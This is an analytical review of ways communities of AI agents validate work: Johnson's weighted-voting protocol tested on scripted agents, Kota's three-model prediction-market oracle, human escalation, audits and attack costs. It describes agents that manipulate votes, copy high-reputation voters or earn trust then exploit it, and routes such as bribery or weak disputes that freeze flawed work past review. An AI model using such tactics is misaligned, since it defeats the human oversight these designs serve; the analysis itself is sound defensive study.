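In Johnson's simulation, the total is the weights of the reviewers in favour minus the weights of those against. A total of 0.6 or more means acceptance, −0.3 or less means rejection, and anything in between goes to arbitration. Suppose reviewers with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 vote in favour, and reviewers with weights of 0.7 and 0.6 vote against. The total is 0.4, so the case goes to arbitration, although a simple majority would have accepted the work. But if all five reviewers have a weight of 0.75, a three-to-two vote in favour gives a total of 0.75, and the community accepts the work without arbitration. When all five vote and have equal weights of at least 0.6, the rule is the same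 as a simple majority, and even three-to-two votes never go to arbitration.

The arbiter judges whether the discussion was fair, whether reviewers answered each argument and whether anyone coordinated votes. It does not judge the work itself, so it may catch manipulation but not a flaw that all the honest reviewers missed.

After acceptance, a trusted agent can dispute the work before a new panel that excludes the original reviewers. Removing work takes more reviewers and a higher threshold than accepting it did. An agent gains reputation if its dispute succeeds and loses some if it fails. Agents can dispute each contribution only a limited number of times, after which software freezes it in its current state and alerts the administrators. An attacker could exploit this by filing weak disputes against a flawed contribution until it reaches the limit. If the administrators are slow to respond,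 the flawed work stays in the knowledge base and no agent can challenge it.

### What the simulation tested

Johnson tested parts of the protocol with 100 scripted agents, which follow fixed rules and are not language models. The agents came in seven types, and he tried two mixes of them.

| Type | Moderate adversity | High adversity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 25% | Votes on quality |
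| Lazy | 15% | 10% | Approves everything |
| Malicious | 10% | 20% | Manipulates votes |
| Broken | 10% | 10% | Fails from time to time |
| Strategic | 10% | 15% | Exploits the rules without breaking them |
| Sycophantic | 10% | 10% | Copies the voter with the highest reputation |
| Adaptive | 5% | 10% | Earns trust, then exploits it |

In each run, the agents judged 1,000 contributions, with five reviewers for each. Every contribution had a hidden quality score from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.7 counted as good. The table shows averages over 30 runs.

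| How the community decided | Precision, moderate | Precision, high | Recall, moderate | Recall, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| Without discussion | 82.5% | 80.3% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% | 97.1% | 90.6% |
| Without secret votes | 74.4% | 72.1% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Simple majority | 79.1% | 74.0% | 97.1% | 90.3% |
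| Single curator | 69.0% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 77.1% |
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% | 100% | 100% |

Removing secret votes lowered precision the most, by 8.2 points at moderate adversity and 8.6 at high adversity. Reputation weights added 3.2 and 6.9 points respectively, and discussion made no statistically significant difference.

These results depend heavily on how Johnson wrote the agents. One type copies any votes it can see, so hiding the votes was bound to help, and the size of the benefit depends on how many such agents there are. Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for independent first verdicts, because they used language models. Johnson simulated discussion by making the agents that took part more accurate, without any exchange of arguments, so the result doesn't show whether arguments help real reviewers.

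The simulation also left out the first and last stages of the protocol, so every contribution went to a vote and no arbiter decided anything. Johnson reports that no agent ever broke enough rules to trigger a sanction, but this contradicts his own results, in which 3.3% of honest and broken agents received a serious sanction at moderate adversity and 6.8% at high adversity.

His main claim, that the protocol holds up better than a majority vote as conditions get worse, is true within the simulation. The fall in precision is a poor measure of this because the submitted work also got worse. When a community accepts everything, its precision equals the share of good work, which fell from 50.9% to 43.0%. If every version of the community received the same mix of work, the full protocol would judge about 89% of contributions correctly at both levels of adversity, while the majority vote would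 fall from about 85% to 82%.

#### Why the single curator did badly

The curator's low scores are weak evidence against central judges, because Johnson doesn't state how accurate he made the curator. He describes it only as an agent with a high reputation that decides everything. By the same calculation as before, it was right about 73% of the time at moderate adversity and 70% at high adversity.

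Under Condorcet's formula, five independent reviewers who are each right 73% of the time reach a correct majority 87% of the time, close to the 85% in the simulation. The curator therefore did worse mainly because one mediocre reviewer is less accurate than five. A judge that was right 92% of the time would have outperformed the full protocol, but the simulation doesn't show whether a community has such a judge.

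#### A test on human ratings

Johnson also applied the protocol to 202,315 ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users rate notes that add context to posts. His protocol matched the official decision on 98.9% of notes, compared with 99.1% for a simple majority.

The protocol did slightly better on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%, a difference of about three notes) and worse on notes with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%, about seven notes). Community Notes calculates its official decisions from users' ratings, so the test measures how often the protocol agrees with another voting rule, not how often it is right.

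### Three models that settle bets

Prediction markets offer a better test with language models, because somebody eventually has to establish what happened. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, such as a team winning a title. At the deadline, an oracle decides whether the event occurred. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether several models make a better oracle than one.

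The 1,189 yes-or-no questions came from Kalshi, a regulated American market whose staff had already settled them. Kota used only questions that closed after April 2025, so that the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. For each question, all three models received the same search results, with up to ten sources.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
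| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.2% |
| Majority of the three | 82.9% |
| Votes weighted by each model's stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Majority after a debate | 76.1% |

(The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results tables.)

The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and the majority vote beat the best single model by only about six questions. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time. The confidence-weighted vote beat the best model by about twelve questions. Kota calls that improvement significant, but the paper's significance tests compare the group methods only with one another, not with the best model.

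#### Did debate make the models worse?

The models answered separately in the first round of the debate and could revise their answers in the second. By Kota's count, they changed 88 of 3,567 individual answers in the second round, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers. Confident models did talk others out of correct answers, but not often enough to explain the low accuracy that Kota blames on them.

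Most of the gap must therefore have existed before the models read one another's reasoning. When all three models agreed from the start of a debate, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they agreed in the experiment without debate. The two experiments used different instructions for the first answer, which may partly explain the difference. A fair test would have compared the vote before each debate with the vote after it.

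The debate did little good either, as accuracy on the disputed questions was not much better than a coin toss. The models disagreed on 187 questions after the first round. They agreed on 58 of these in the second round, and 57% of the agreed answers were right. On the other 129, the majority was right 53% of the time.

### Which cases should go to a person?

Kota then looked for signs that an answer needed human review, an obvious one being disagreement among the models. In the experiment without debate, the majority answer was right on 88.3% of the 978 questions where all three models agreed, but on only 57.8% of the 211 where they split.

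But the majority made 203 mistakes, and the models were unanimous in more than half of them (114). A community that asked people to decide only the split votes would never review those 114.

When the models agree, their stated confidence helps to show whether the shared answer is right. They were right on 97.9% of the 563 questions where they agreed with high average confidence (about 0.91 or more on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 75.4% of the questions where they agreed with less confidence. When they disagreed, confidence made almost no difference.

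The next table applies these rates to 1,000 questions, assuming that a person takes 15 minutes per question and never makes a mistake.

| What people decide | Questions for people | Hours of human work | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 171 |
| Split votes | 177 | 44 | 96 |
| Everything except confident agreement | 526 | 132 | 10 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 250 | 0 |

Confidence makes escalation much more effective here but triples the human work. The figures may be too favourable, because Kota chose the cutoff for high confidence using the same questions he used to measure accuracy. No people took part in the study, and real people would make some mistakes. If they were right 95% of the time, the third policy would leave about 36 wrong answers instead of 10.

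The unanimous mistakes often came from the shared search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources named him as a host, so all three models answered no. A community can avoid some of these mistakes by having reviewers search for evidence separately. Kota suggests letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient, which would send such questions to a person.

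At the other extreme, *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a publishing system for AI agents in which a person makes the final decision on every paper. Agents first attack the paper in a private test, then specialist agents review it, and finally other agents earn reputation by finding flaws that lead to revisions. The person sees the reviews and the attacks before deciding. Software excludes any reviewer whose registered history shows a model lineage shared with the author, although an operator could lie when registering the agent.

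Dogah reports no test of the system, but argues that it would catch more flaws than ordinary review for the same total effort, because attackers find flaws that specialists miss. This doesn't follow, because replacing specialists with attackers also makes the community less likely to catch flaws that only specialists can see. If ten specialists each have an independent 10% chance of spotting such a flaw, at least one of them will find it 65% of the time. Replacing five of them with attackers lowers that to 41%. The best mix of specialists and attackers therefore depends on which kinds of flaw are common.

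### What escalation costs and what it misses

If five reviewers vote on each of 1,000 contributions, the community needs 5,000 reviews. If it votes only on contributions that draw an objection, and a tenth of them do, it needs 500. But a lack of objections is evidence that work is valid only if somebody has checked it. According to Kota, people dispute about 1.5% of the answers proposed to UMA's oracle. The low rate could mean that nearly all the answers are right or that hardly anyone checks them.

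A community should therefore count the reading as part of the effort required. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 contributions are invalid, and each reviewer independently objects to 70% of the invalid contributions and one in 30 of the valid ones. The community assigns reviewers to every contribution. If any of them objects, a new panel of five decides by simple majority whether the contribution is valid.

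| Procedure | Reviews needed | Invalid contributions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, then a vote if there is an objection | 1,500 | 41 |
| Two readers, then a vote if either objects | 2,750 | 24 |
| Three readers, then a vote if any objects | 3,922 | 19 |
| Five votes on everything | 5,000 | 16 |

All four procedures rarely reject valid work. With two readers, the community needs 45% fewer reviews than with a full vote but accepts about eight more invalid contributions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. A community could use one reader for a minor edit and a full vote for a widely used dataset.

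The calculation changes if reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose 20 of the 100 invalid contributions fool every reviewer because the reviewers all run on the same model. Nobody objects to these 20, so the community accepts them under any of the four procedures. Under escalation, they never reach the arbiter or the human administrators, so it doesn't matter how well either would have judged them.

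A random audit is one way to find them. With two readers, about 868 contributions in this example would pass without an objection. If a person carefully checks 50 of them, the sample has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 20. If the person recognises the flaw in even one, the community will know what to look for in the rest. The audit adds 5% to the number of contributions that somebody examines closely, and it is the only part of the procedure that doesn't depend on an agent noticing something wrong.

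### The mechanisms side by side

The table compares five ways to decide whether work is valid. It leaves out payments for honest verdicts, which a community can add to any vote to encourage careful reviewing.

| | Majority vote | Reputation-weighted vote | Single judge | Automatic check | Acceptance unless challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy with shared errors** | Often little better than one reviewer | Similar, and may reward the shared error | Repeats the judge's own errors | Avoids reviewers' errors, but repeats any flaw in the check | Accepts whatever no reader notices |
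| **Cost per decision** | One review per voter | The same, plus keeping and testing records | One review | Hard to write, usually cheap to run | A reading or two, and more after a challenge |
| **Speed** | Waits for a quorum | Waits for a quorum | Fast until cases pile up | Seconds for a proof, days for a long rerun | A fixed waiting period |
| **Fake identities** | Very weak | Better if new accounts earn weight slowly | Strong if outsiders choose the judge | Strong | They can't force acceptance, but can object to everything |
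| **Bribery** | Attacker needs most of the panel | Attacker may need only a few top agents | Attacker needs one agent | Attacker needs whoever controls the check | Attacker needs everyone who would object |
| **Correct minority** | Loses | Loses unless it has a strong record | Wins if it persuades the judge | Wins if the check covers the point | Can force a review, but may lose it |
| **Accountability** | Spread over the voters | Spread, but with a record for each voter | Clear | Clear if someone maintains the check | Weak when nobody objected |

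Weighting votes by reputation protects against fake identities, but it can make bribery easier. Suppose a panel has two reviewers with a weight of 0.95 each and eight newer ones with a weight of 0.2 each. The first two have a combined weight of 1.9 and the other eight have 1.6, so an attacker can control the result by bribing just those two. If all votes counted equally, the attacker would have to bribe six reviewers. Capping each reviewer's share of the total weight would reduce this risk, but it would also give newer accounts more influence.

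Accepting work unless an agent challenges it gives a correct minority the best protection at first, because one agent can force a review. That advantage disappears if the review is an ordinary vote, so the review panel should rule on the specific flaw the agent named. Requiring a deposit from challengers can discourage the use of fake accounts to object to everything.

Reputation is more useful for verdicts that a rerun can later confirm or refute than for verdicts on importance. A high reputation score for judging importance may reflect only agreement with other reviewers.

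### Matching the mechanism to the question

A single paper can raise all three kinds of validity question, so a community can use a different mechanism for each part. Suppose an agent submits a paper with a theorem and a formal proof in Lean, an experiment in which its method beats an older one by four points, and a claim that the method is new and important.

**The proof needs an automatic check.** Adding a vote would do more harm than good. If the community also required approval from a majority of five reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, it would reject 163 of every 1,000 valid proofs that pass the checker. Reviewers are more useful for examining the checker and deciding whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

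Accepted proofs should stay provisional for a time, so that any agent, whatever its reputation, can submit a file like prover-rho's that demonstrates a flaw in the checker. A single adjudicator can run the file, and if the flaw is real, the community can suspend every proof that relied on that flaw.

**The experiment needs a rerun.** Before the rerun starts, the community should decide how close a new result must be to count as a match. It can then accept the four-point difference provisionally and assign one agent to repeat the experiment from the code and data. Reputation is useful for choosing that agent. If the first rerun fails, two more agents can try, preferably on different models and with their own setup, so they don't repeat a mistake in the first rerun. An adjudicator might decide whether a failed rerun followed the plan, but if sound reruns give conflicting results, the community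 can leave the result unsettled and publish all the numbers.

**Novelty and importance need judgement.** The community can collect sealed votes from agents that run on different models and search the literature separately. It should hold separate votes on novelty and importance, since a paper can have one without the other. An agent that finds an earlier paper with the same method should be able to reopen the novelty vote, because the other agents can check that paper. A person can review split votes and a random sample of unanimous ones.

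A central judge makes more sense if the community has to act on the answer, for example by giving one of several projects the last block of computing time. The decision then can't stay open, and someone has to be responsible for it. A paper in a shared library doesn't need a single verdict. Its entry could record that the checker accepted the proof, that one of two reruns reproduced the experiment, and that reviewers voted three to two that the method was new. An agent that needs only the theorem could build on it immediately, while one that wants to use the method could wait for another rerun.
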